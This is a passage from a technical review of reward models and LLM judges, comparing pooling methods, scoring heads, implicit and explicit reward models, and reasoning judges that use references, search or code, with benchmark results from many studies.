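| Qwen3-8B | AdaJudge | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 71.1 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

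With Qwen3-8B, last-token and mean pooling tie overall, but mean pooling is 8.8 points better on hard comparisons and 7.1 points worse on easy ones. Mean pooling reduces the style bias but does not improve the judgment of content. Its advantage on hard comparisons does not extend to Phi-3.5-mini, where it is worse on both normal and hard comparisons.

Miao and colleagues argue that last-token pooling suits mathematics and code, where a single step can decide whether an answer is correct, and that mean pooling suits safety. Their results only partly support this. With both Qwen backbones, the two methods differ by at most 0.6 points in mathematics and in code. On safety, mean pooling scores 2.7 and 5.0 points higher with the Qwen backbones but 6.4 points lower with Phi-3.5-mini.

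AdaJudge has the best overall accuracy with all three backbones. With Phi-3.5-mini, however, its accuracy on hard comparisons, in which the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is elaborate, is only 21.1%, compared with 34.7% for last-token pooling. Its overall accuracy is still higher because its accuracy on easy comparisons improves by 13.1 points. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore choose the model that makes more errors on hard comparisons.

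AdaJudge also has more trainable weights than the other designs, so the main comparison cannot show whether its pooling or its extra layers caused the gain. Further tests with Qwen3-4B help to separate the two:

| Pooling | Extra layers | Overall | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | no | 69.4 | 41.4 |
| Mean | yes | 67.4 | 34.8 |
| Attention | yes | 69.5 | 38.7 |
| All three combined | no | 69.8 | 39.6 |
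| All three combined | yes | 70.8 | 43.7 |

Combining the three kinds of pooling without the extra layers scores only 0.4 points higher overall than plain mean pooling, and it scores lower on hard comparisons. Adding the extra layers to mean pooling lowers both scores. Only combined pooling with the extra layers improves both, by 1.4 points overall and 2.3 points on hard comparisons, and differences of that size could come from chance variation between training runs.

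The team's second test was JudgeBench, a set of about 350 answer pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code where one answer is objectively correct. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 63.1% for last-token pooling, 63.4% for mean pooling and 66.0% for AdaJudge. AdaJudge's lead over last-token pooling is about ten pairs.

The choice of pooling method made even less difference in a model that judges images and video. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy over six benchmarks of 64.8% with last-token pooling and 64.6% with mean pooling. Three ways of combining the first and last tokens did slightly worse. The model places all candidate answers in one sequence, so each answer's hidden state can depend on the answers before it. The result may therefore not apply to models that score answers separately.

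### Reading the score at the wrong token

Last-token pooling also requires software to find the right token. Programs usually score answers in batches and add padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. If a program takes the hidden state at the final position, it may score a padding token instead of the end of the answer. Miao and colleagues avoid this by selecting the last token that is not padding.

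Even that rule can fail if the same token is used both for padding and to mark the end of a turn. A program that looks for the first padding token would then read the score at the end of the first turn. In a longer conversation, the competing answers share that turn, so they would receive identical scores and pairwise accuracy would be exactly 50%. Reading the score partway through an answer would be nearly as bad, since Nikulkov's standard reward model was close to chance on half-finished answers.

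Two simple tests reveal these faults. An answer should get the same score, apart from rounding, whether it is alone or in a batch with longer answers. Changing only the last answer in a long conversation should change the score.

### Larger heads

A linear head cannot represent every rule, even when the pooled vector contains all the necessary information. Suppose the vector has two features, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 or −1, and an answer is correct exactly when $a=b$. For any weighted sum, the scores of the two correct cases, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, add up to the same total as the scores of the two wrong cases, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both correct cases therefore cannot outscore both wrong ones. A head with a hidden layer can solve this problem:

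$$r=\mathbf{w}_2^{\top}\,\phi(W_1\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_1)+b_2,$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function applied to each component. One common choice is SiLU, which multiplies a number $z$ by $\sigma(z)$.

A version of the margin bound still applies. If $\phi$ has a slope of at most $L$ (about 1.1 for SiLU), then

$$|m|\le L\,\|\mathbf{w}_2\|\,\|W_1\|\,\|\mathbf{h}_c-\mathbf{h}_w\|,$$

where $\|W_1\|$ is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. A larger head can use the pooled vector in more ways, but it cannot recover a difference that pooling has removed.

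Two experiments with multimodal models, which judge answers about images as well as text, compared different heads. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, trained a seven-billion-parameter backbone on about 200,000 preference pairs and reported these accuracies on two benchmarks, in percent:

| Layers in the head | Nonlinear function | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 71.2 | 87.1 |
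| 2 | none | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| 2 | Tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 |
| 2 | SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| 3 | SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| 4 | SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 |

The team conclude that two layers with SiLU work best and a single layer works worst, although the four-layer head did worse than the single layer on VL-RewardBench. Two layers without a nonlinear function between them can represent only what one layer can, because multiplying by two matrices in turn equals multiplying by their product. Yet this head scored 2.9 points higher than the single layer on MM-RLHF. That difference must come from training or chance, and it is half the best head's gain over the single layer.

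Yang's team found smaller effects. Across their six benchmarks, a linear head averaged 64.0%, two layers with SiLU 64.8% and two layers with Tanh 60.5%. The teams' results also differ on VL-RewardBench, which both used. In Yang's experiment, the linear head scored 62.0% on that benchmark, two layers with SiLU 62.1% and two layers with Tanh 69.1%.

The head made more difference in a text-only experiment in *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026), which uses a reward model to rate the questions peer reviewers ask about scientific papers. Experts gave each question three yes-or-no ratings: whether it takes effort to answer, cites evidence, and refers to the paper's actual content. With a frozen backbone and pooling over the last 50 tokens, a standard multilayer head predicted 65% of the ratings correctly, and a head containing small transformer layers predicted 72%. Training the backbone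 as well raised these figures only to 67% and 73%.

Both heads received the same kind of pooled vector from the same frozen network, so the seven-point gap suggests that the vector contained evidence of quality that the simpler head did not extract. But the experts rated only 572 questions for training and testing combined, so part of the gap could be chance. The team also trained on separate ratings instead of preference pairs, and none of the ratings measured whether an answer was correct.

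The Skywork-Reward-V2 models provide the best evidence that a simple design can work. They apply a linear head to the last token, and the versions built on Llama 3.1 8B were about twice as accurate on RM-Bench's hard comparisons as Miao's best design. The Skywork models trained on hundreds of times as many pairs, so the comparison does not show which head is better, but it does show that this design does not by itself keep accuracy on hard comparisons low.

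### What the hidden states contain beyond the score

A linear head's score does not depend on any part of the pooled vector that is perpendicular to $\mathbf{w}$. If those parts contain evidence of correctness, a different head could rank answers better without any change to the backbone.

Some results suggest that the pooled vectors contain evidence of correctness that the score does not reflect. For example, Fein and colleagues corrected for hedging by removing a direction from a Skywork model's pooled vectors, which made the model much better at ranking hedged correct answers first. Removing a direction cannot add information about which answer is right, so the vectors must already have contained some that the penalty for hedging had outweighed.

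Razin's team also examined hidden states before any reward training. They took answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement and found the linear head that separated the two groups by the widest margin. That head ranked reworded versions of the answers correctly in 100% of cases for language models trained to follow instructions and about 97% for models without that training. The backbone evidently represented agreement independently of the wording. The result may not extend to correctness, because whether a statement is true is harder to represent than whether a reply says yes or no.

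Nadaf's software follows the score through the network instead. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the final hidden state is the sum of these contributions. Ignoring the final normalisation, the score is therefore also a sum:

$$r=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{embed}}+\sum_{\ell}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{a}_\ell+\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{m}_\ell\right)+b,$$

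where $\mathbf{h}_{\text{embed}}$ is the input to the first layer, and $\mathbf{a}_\ell$ and $\mathbf{m}_\ell$ are the outputs of layer $\ell$'s two parts, its attention block and its feedforward block. In the Skywork model, the margin on correctness pairs first reached half of its final size about 91% of the way through the layers. The largest contributions came from the last few feedforward blocks. In ArmoRM, whose head predicts several qualities, the margin reached half its size after 64% of the layers on average, with much more variation between pairs.

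A block near the end of the network can contribute a lot to the score even if the network doesn't detect errors there. Nadaf tested this by replacing the output of one block at a time with its output for the other answer in the pair, then measuring how much the score changed. For a pair that tested helpfulness, the last feedforward block contributed most to the margin, but replacing it had almost no effect, while replacing the first feedforward block had the largest effect. Across three pairs, the rank correlation between a block's contribution and its causal effect averaged −0.26 in the Skywork model and −0.03 in ArmoRM. With one pair per category, these figures are only a reason to avoid treating contributions as causes.

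All of these measurements concern the component along $\mathbf{w}$, so they cannot show what information the head leaves unused. A direct test would freeze a trained reward model and use correctness labels to fit a new linear classifier, called a probe, to its pooled hidden states. If the probe ranked new pairs of correct and incorrect answers much better than the original head, the pooled states would contain useful evidence that the head does not use. The test pairs should cover subjects absent from the probe's training data, and the correct answer should have the better style in half of them. Otherwise the probe could succeed by using cues other than correctness. If the probe also failed, the evidence could be missing from the pooled states or be in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. Fitting the same kind of probe to the hidden states of individual tokens could show whether pooling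 had removed the evidence.

### Scores from token probabilities

An implicit reward model has no head to choose. With $\pi$ for the language model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, its score is a sum over the answer's tokens:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\sum_{k}\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})},$$

where $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before $y_k$ and $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. Developers can train it on the same pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss as a model with a head. Earlier studies had found that implicit models often rank new answers less accurately, and Razin and colleagues set out to explain why.

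The simplest case has one-token answers and a frozen backbone. Let $\mathbf{h}_x$ be the hidden state after the question, and let $\mathbf{u}_v$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for token $v$. The log probabilities of two answers $v$ and $v'$ differ by $(\mathbf{u}_v-\mathbf{u}_{v'})^{\top}\mathbf{h}_x$, so training on that pair changes only the rows for $v$ and $v'$. Training on "yes" and "no" doesn't change the rows for "certainly" and "never", so the scores of those two answers stay equal and accuracy on them stays at 50%, however long training continues. An explicit reward model computes its hidden state after reading the answer, so it can score "certainly" like "yes" if the backbone represents the two words similarly.

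With longer answers, training can actively reverse the ranking. One update changes the implicit score of an unseen answer by a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the unseen answer and one from a training answer. Each term contains the inner product of the hidden states before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient. For token $v$ in the unseen answer and token $v'$ in the chosen answer, the coefficient is

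$$\rho=\mathbf{1}[v=v']-p'(v)-p(v')+\sum_{u}p(u)\,p'(u),$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the next-token probabilities at the two places. Suppose that at both places "yes" has probability 0.5, "certainly" has 0.3, and many rare tokens share the rest. If both answers use "yes", the coefficient is about 0.34, so similar hidden states raise the unseen answer's score. If the unseen answer uses "certainly", it is about −0.46, so similar hidden states lower it. Raising the probability of one word takes probability away from its synonyms.

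Razin's team tested this with statements that a language model could agree or disagree with. In the training pairs, the preferred answer agreed with the statement, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected answer disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". The test also included reworded answers, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward not really". The table shows average accuracy for four small language models.

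| Answers | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, questions from training | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| Reworded, new questions | 1.00 | 0.019 |

An accuracy of 2% is far below chance, so the implicit models had learned to score the reworded disagreement above the reworded agreement. The exact figure may depend on the particular sentences, since the test used only a few. For example, the reworded agreement begins with "My", as did some of the rejected training answers. If that opening lowered its score, the models were still scoring the words instead of the meaning.

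### Checking an answer without being able to write it

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model does not need to learn to write correct answers to recognise them. This counts against the explanation that implicit models are weaker because they have to learn a harder task, which is based on the fact that raising an answer's implicit score raises its probability relative to the reference model. In the proof, they take the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Every correct answer then scores exactly $\delta$ more than every wrong one, while the total probability of a correct answer grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

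With $\beta=0.01$ and a margin of 0.05, that factor is about 148. If the reference model wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new model would still need millions of attempts to write one. With the same $\beta$ and a margin of 2, the factor is $e^{200}$, and the limit rules nothing out. But a correct ranking needs only a positive margin, so the argument holds for pairwise accuracy.

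The team also ran a test with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that follow a network's links, visit every point once and return to the start. Finding one is generally much harder than checking one. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the explicit version ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly and the implicit version 99.3%. When asked to produce a valid route for each network, the implicit version never succeeded.

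The experiment shows that a model can check answers it cannot write, but the errors were probably obvious. Each network had about 17 of its 45 possible links, so a random route through all ten points would use about six missing links. A route with only one missing link would be more like a proof with one wrong step.

### Changes of wording and changes of subject

The more realistic experiments used six language models with one to eight billion parameters. Razin's team trained explicit and implicit reward models from them on 2,000 general chat pairs from UltraFeedback and, separately, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of math solutions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

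| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | similar chat pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | similar mathematics pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit models did better when the wording changed, as the theory predicts. The gap was largest on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, but it is hard to interpret because those pairs contain a formatting shortcut. The explicit models reached 98.8% accuracy after training on only 1,000 pairs, which suggests that they used something easier to detect than mathematical errors.

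Implicit models trained on chat did better by 9.9 points when tested on mathematics and code, the closest tests of correctness for such models. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open, but the formula for the implicit score suggests one possibility. If two answers begin with the same $k$ tokens, those tokens contribute equally to both scores, so the margin depends only on the tokens that follow. RewardBench's code pairs match working programs with versions that contain a bug. An implicit model scores the changed tokens directly, while an explicit model with last-token pooling depends on the backbone to carry the difference to the last token.

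The team tested whether reading every token explains the gap between explicit and implicit models. They trained explicit models on the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer, and implicit models without a reference model, but the gap remained. They designed these tests to find out why implicit models do worse, so the results do not establish why implicit models do better on mathematics and code.

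### Why RM-Bench favoured implicit models

In RM-Bench (2024), Liu, Yao and colleagues found that implicit models tended to do better than models with heads, even when both were trained on the same preference data. This seems to contradict the case for explicit models.

The choice of test questions explains part of the disagreement. Mathematics and code make up half of RM-Bench's overall score, but most public preference data at the time consisted of general chat. RM-Bench therefore largely tested many of the models on new subjects, where Razin's team also found that implicit models did better. The chat questions may favour implicit models too, because a planted error can change a single word and these models are sensitive to individual tokens. That sensitivity is a weakness when two phrases mean the same thing.

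Length may also contribute. For a token that the reference model itself would write, the average contribution to the implicit score is

$$\beta\,E_{v\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\le 0,$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. Extra text in the reference model's usual style therefore tends to lower the score, which would help in comparisons where the wrong answer is longer. This fits the result for SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, which did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones. It need not hold for every implicit model, since training on pairs that favour long answers can raise the probability of the extra text.

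## When the network cannot tell which answer is right

Cleaner labels and a better head help only if the backbone's hidden states contain evidence of which answer is right. That evidence can be missing because the backbone's weights do not encode the fact that decides the question, or because the backbone cannot do the necessary calculation while it processes the answer.

### Facts the backbone does not know

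Suppose a user asks when a village railway station opened, and one answer gives the right year, 1871, while another gives 1874. The two answers produce different hidden states, but if nothing in the backbone's pretraining linked the station to either year, the difference is unrelated to which year is right.

Let $q$ be the probability that the first answer is right, given everything in both answers' hidden states. The best that any head can do is pick the more probable answer, so its accuracy is at most

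$$E[\max(q,\,1-q)].$$

When $q$ is one half for every pair, the limit is 50%, however large the head is.

A correct label on this pair teaches the model only about this station. If the backbone contains the deciding fact for a share $k$ of new questions and no relevant information about the rest, pairwise accuracy is $k+(1-k)/2$ and best-of-4 accuracy is $k+(1-k)/4$. With $k=0.6$, these are 80% and 70%. Perfect labels on other questions do not change $k$. Accuracy is lower if the pretraining text repeated a mistake, because the backbone may then favour 1874.

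Style cues also matter more when the backbone has no information about the year, because even a tiny bonus for a longer or more confident answer then decides the ranking.

Results for reward models of different sizes fit this account. On the benchmark of Malik and colleagues, the Skywork V2 model was about 22 points more accurate on Factuality, but only about 5 points more accurate on Math, with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone than with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. We would expect this pattern if larger networks store more facts, but they also differ in other ways, so stored knowledge may not explain the whole gain.

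In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same method to train reward models from four backbones. They cut web pages about mathematics into passages and trained each model to score a passage's real continuation above continuations from other passages. RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 33.2 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model to 57.0 for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two backbones with three billion parameters scored 36.2 and 46.2, so size alone did not determine the score. Unlike the Llama backbones, the Qwen backbones had also been trained to follow instructions.

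### Calculations that do not fit in one pass

Suppose a user asks for 4,837 × 2,659, and two answers give only a result: 12,861,583, which is right, and 12,851,683, which is wrong. Both have the right size, the same last two digits and the same digit sum, so quick checks cannot separate them. A backbone may have learned the rules of multiplication perfectly and still fail here, because identifying the right answer requires carrying out the multiplication.

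Each layer of a scalar model works on the output of the layer below, so a backbone with $L$ layers can perform at most $L$ layers of computation in sequence before producing the score, however long the answer is. An eight-billion-parameter Llama backbone has 32 layers. A language model that writes out its reasoning feeds each new token back into the first layer, so after $T$ tokens its verdict can depend on up to about $(T+1)L$ layers in sequence, or roughly 16,000 for 500 tokens and 32 layers.

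A network could in principle do some calculations that have more steps than it has layers, including multiplication, because they split into parts that can be done in parallel. But the network has to have learned a parallel method, and there may not be one for a program in which every step depends on the one before.

Correct labels show the model which product was right in each training pair, but it still has to calculate each new product within the same layers, and a larger head adds only a layer or two. Instead of calculating the product, the model may learn partial checks, such as comparing last digits, which catch only some wrong products.

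Answers that show their working are easier to judge because a reward model can check many lines in parallel. Small reward models checked routes through graphs with at least 98% accuracy, and those routes can also be checked in parallel because each link is a separate check. The limit should matter most for answers that give only a result or skip steps, and for programs that the model has to trace.

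### Scalar models trained on checked answers

How much a network can do in a single pass depends partly on its training. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI sampled many solutions to school mathematics problems, labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a model, which they called a verifier, to predict the label. The verifier then chose among new solutions.

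*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does the same for code. The team collected programs that a language model wrote while training on 24,000 programming problems, and counted a program as right only if it passed every test. They then trained a scalar reward model on pairs of right and wrong programs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Given one right and one wrong program, the reward model scored the right one higher 87.9% of the time.

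That figure is probably too high for code in general, because the programs came from the same language model and the same problems as the training pairs. The reward model could have learned that language model's typical mistakes. On RM-Bench's code questions, the reward model scored 76.9%, compared with 73.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. It also scored higher in mathematics, 79.9% to 75.0%, although its training pairs contained only code.

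The scores were also useful for reinforcement learning. An eight-billion-parameter language model trained with these scores solved an average of 38.6% of problems across four coding benchmarks. The same model solved 37.0% when trained directly on test results and 29.3% when trained with Skywork's scores. When Zhu and colleagues instead labeled programs as correct if they passed more than 70% of the tests, the average fell from 38.6% to 37.9%.

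A reward model can correctly judge, in a single pass, many programs that general reward models misjudge. The near-chance accuracy of some 2024 models on Python programs therefore does not show that their backbones could do no better. Training on labels from a reliable check can develop abilities that training on preference pairs did not, but it cannot supply a missing fact or add layers.

### Reasoning before the verdict

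A generative reward model, or judge, can do the calculation in writing. For the product above, it could work out 4,837 × 2,600 and 4,837 × 59, add them, and compare the total with each answer.

*Generative Verifiers*, a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, applied this to the kind of problem Cobbe's team had used. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that a generative verifier choosing among 16 solutions to each GSM8K problem reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for a verifier that used the same base model but returned only a score. The gain of 2.4 points is small, but the largest possible gain was nine points.

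The kind of reasoning a judge uses also matters. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges on two styles. For the breadth style, they sampled several critiques of the same pair and merged them into one list of criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and tone. For the depth style, the judge first solved the task, then assessed the answers against its own solution using only a few criteria. All the judges started from the same eight-billion-parameter model and were trained on 9,000 written examples, then by reinforcement learning on 21,000 pairs, with rewards for correct verdicts.

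The table gives average accuracy in percent on preference tasks, where the better answer is a matter of judgment, and on correctness tasks.

| Reasoning style | Preference, before RL | Preference, after RL | Correctness, before RL | Correctness, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| Breadth for preference, depth for correctness | 70.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 78.7 |

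Before reinforcement learning, the breadth and depth styles differed from ordinary reasoning by 0.6 to 2.3 points. Afterwards, breadth and depth tied on preference, but depth led by 6.2 points on correctness. Most of that lead came from breadth doing poorly, since depth beat ordinary reasoning by only 1.3 points. A longer list of criteria may give a polished wrong answer more ways to rank above a correct one.

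Having the judge solve the task first helps when the problem is too little calculation. It helps much less with the question about the railway station's opening year, because a judge that never learned the year cannot work it out by writing more. If the judge's own solution is wrong, it may also reject a correct answer that differs from that solution.

### Reading both answers together

A scalar model scores each answer without reading the other. A judge that reads both can look for their differences and concentrate on them.

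*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, using 500 pairs of programs written for about 60 programming olympiad problems. In each pair, one program had passed hidden tests and the other had failed them. When the judge assessed each program alone and answered yes or no, both verdicts were right for 59.2% of the pairs. When it read both programs and chose the one more likely to pass, it was right for 86.2%.

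The two figures measure different things. Getting a pair right with single verdicts requires a yes for the accepted program and a no for the wrong one. A comparison requires only the right order. The judge said yes to 96.4% of the accepted programs and no to 62.2% of the wrong ones, which is enough to work out all four outcomes:

| | Wrong program: no | Wrong program: yes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted program: yes | 59.2% | 37.2% |
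| Accepted program: no | 3.0% | 0.6% |

In 40.2% of the pairs, both programs got the same verdict. Counting these ties as half a success gives a pairwise accuracy of

$$59.2\%+\tfrac12(37.2\%+3.0\%)=79.3\%.$$

The fairer gap is therefore about 7 points. Most of the apparent 27-point gap arises because the judge answered "yes" too often. A scalar reward model returns a graded score and rarely produces ties, so the 59.2% does not estimate how such a model would perform.

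Repeated single verdicts can also make up much of the difference. On 64 hard problems with 20 candidate programs each, 280 single verdicts per problem picked a correct program 26% of the time, while 40 comparisons, a seventh as many calls, did so 23% of the time. A random choice was correct 11% of the time, and half the problems had no correct candidate.

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of yes-or-no verdicts by using a scale from 1 to 10, both when grading candidates singly and when comparing them. Its method runs a tournament that pairs candidates with similar records and gives more weight to wins by a wide margin. Across code and mathematics benchmarks, the tournament solved up to 10% more problems than choosing the candidate with the highest single grade.

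They attribute the gain to the lack of a common scale for separate grades. A shift that affects every answer to a question equally would leave the order unchanged, so the errors must come from standards that vary between gradings. If a judge grades the wrong answer leniently and the right one strictly, the order can reverse. Reading both answers at once makes that less likely.

Reinforcement learning, however, needs a score for each answer, and a comparing judge's advantage can disappear when its comparisons are converted into scores. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference data, using the same three-billion-parameter backbone. The generative model ranked answers much better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench but was only slightly better as a source of training rewards. The ranking result does not isolate the effect of reasoning,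 because the generative model also read both answers and learned from people's written reasons for their choices.

The usual conversion takes the probability that the judge gives to the word naming the preferred answer. After a page of reasoning, that probability is often close to 0 or 1, whether the preferred answer is slightly better or far better. Wang and colleagues instead had the judge compare sampled answers with one another and set each answer's reward in proportion to its number of wins:

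$$r(x,y_i)=\alpha\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}[\,y_i\succ y_j\,],$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the judge prefers $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. If the verdicts run in a circle, the method keeps those with the most support in repeated votes. On MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge with fixed answers, ranking-based rewards raised the trained language model's score from 52.9% to 57.3%.

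### Giving the judge the correct answer

The most direct way to make up for missing knowledge is to give the judge a reference answer. The judge then only has to check whether the candidate's answer, such as 1871, matches the reference. Developers can do this when they train a language model on questions with known answers, but not when a user asks something new.

Judges can do this matching very well. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models a question, a reference and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. On science questions from the SciQ dataset, GPT-4o was right 98.5% of the time and GPT-5 97.6%.

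The team then replaced each reference with a false one taken from another question. A judge that followed the reference would accept a candidate that matched it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only to 95.3%. The accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, and that of the version trained to reason at length fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. The weaker judges often rejected a matching answer because it contradicted what they had learned in pretraining.

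This is worrying if the judge's own answer is wrong. The experiment also included questions that a judge had answered wrongly by itself. On those questions, its accuracy was almost the same whether the reference was the true answer or its own wrong one. Judges may therefore follow a reference that corrects their mistake about an obscure fact, and depart from a reference mainly when it contradicts something well known.

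*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without a reference tend to score wrong answers too high, while judges given only a reference give low scores to right answers that the reference omits. For example, if a question asks for a colour of the rainbow and the reference lists only one, a judge may mark down the others.

### Search and code

When a judge has no reference answer, tools can supply the missing information. A web search might find the year the station opened, and one line of Python can compute the exact product.

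Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained an eight-billion-parameter judge to write code, run it, read the output and continue reasoning. During training, the judge received no reward for a wrong verdict. It received the full reward for a correct verdict only if it ran code at most three times and without errors. On questions about safety and general helpfulness, it received the full reward only if it ran no code.

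This judge's largest gains over strong reasoning judges across seven benchmarks were 6.4% when it scored answers singly and 7.7% when it compared pairs. The judges also differed in their training, so code execution may not explain all of the improvement.

Code helps only if the judge tests the right thing. A judge that misreads a problem can write a flawless program for a different problem and reject the correct answer more confidently than it would have without the code. Search can similarly mislead the judge when several pages repeat the same mistake. The evidence for search is also weaker. The AI model that searched the web judged single sentences more accurately than individual crowdworkers did, but that comparison does not separate the effect of searching from the effect of using a different rater.

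### Where reasoning judges fall short

Generative models that reason in writing do not lead scalar models on every kind of correctness question, so written reasoning does not seem to make a judge better at all of them. In Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B by about 12 points on Math (89.8% to 77.6%) but trailed it by about 9 on Factuality (75.5% to 84.6%).

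The Math result fits the account of limited calculation. The Factuality result is harder to explain by stored knowledge, since Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly stores more facts than a backbone with eight billion parameters. Gemini may have judged plausible errors correct too often, as its later version did with wrong programs. The Skywork model may also have picked up clues in answers that language models were instructed to write with errors. Because two other language models supplied the labels, some of Gemini's "mistakes" could be correct.

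Not all generative models share Gemini's pattern. Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7% on Factuality and 74.9% on Math, and LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B, which is also generative, had the highest Factuality score in the same results, 87.2%.

Small reasoning judges can do worse than scalar models of similar size. In *Think Twice* (2025), the reasoning judge JudgeLRM-7B averaged 64.3 over three benchmarks, below even the weaker scalar models, while the scalar INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B averaged 78.8. The paper's own 14-billion-parameter judge, which reasons a second time about likely errors, averaged 84.2. It had the best RM-Bench score in that comparison, 85.9%, but the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 92.8% on RM-Bench. Even Gemini 3 Flash, which Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026, scores only one point higher, at 93.8%. Judges can also be less consistent. In *RMGAP*, a generative judge changed its ranking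 across paraphrases far more often than a much smaller scalar model did.

As with the two answers about the French Revolution, a judge may reach a correct verdict for poor reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split experts' explanations of their preferences into separate points and measured what share of them appeared among a judge's reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's share was almost 50% lower.

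One request asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both models chose the right answer. The larger model recognised that the other answer broke the limit, while o3-mini praised the chosen answer for its emoji and for a heading that gave the length as under 100 characters. Because o3-mini had not checked the length, it could have chosen a wrong answer with the same heading.

Training that rewarded only the verdict made the judge's reasons match the experts' reasons less well. Rewarding both the verdict and the reasons raised the share of matching reasons from 25% to 37% and improved accuracy on JudgeBench by 7 points. The accuracy gain suggests that better reasons help a judge find the right answer. Experts can leave out a valid reason, so a mismatch does not always mean that the judge was wrong.

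Reasoning also takes more computation. A judge that compares every pair among 16 answers makes 120 comparisons and, at 500 tokens each, generates 60,000 tokens, while a scalar model generates none. The full method in *OpenDeepThink*, which rewrites the candidates between rounds of comparison, takes about 285 model calls and 27 minutes per problem. Running tests also takes time. CodeScaler chose among eight programs in 0.31 seconds per problem, while a method that wrote and ran its own unit tests took 3.20 seconds and chose about equally well.

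A developer could save money by using a scalar model to discard most candidates and a judge to compare the rest. The judge would then never read any correct answer that the scalar model had discarded.
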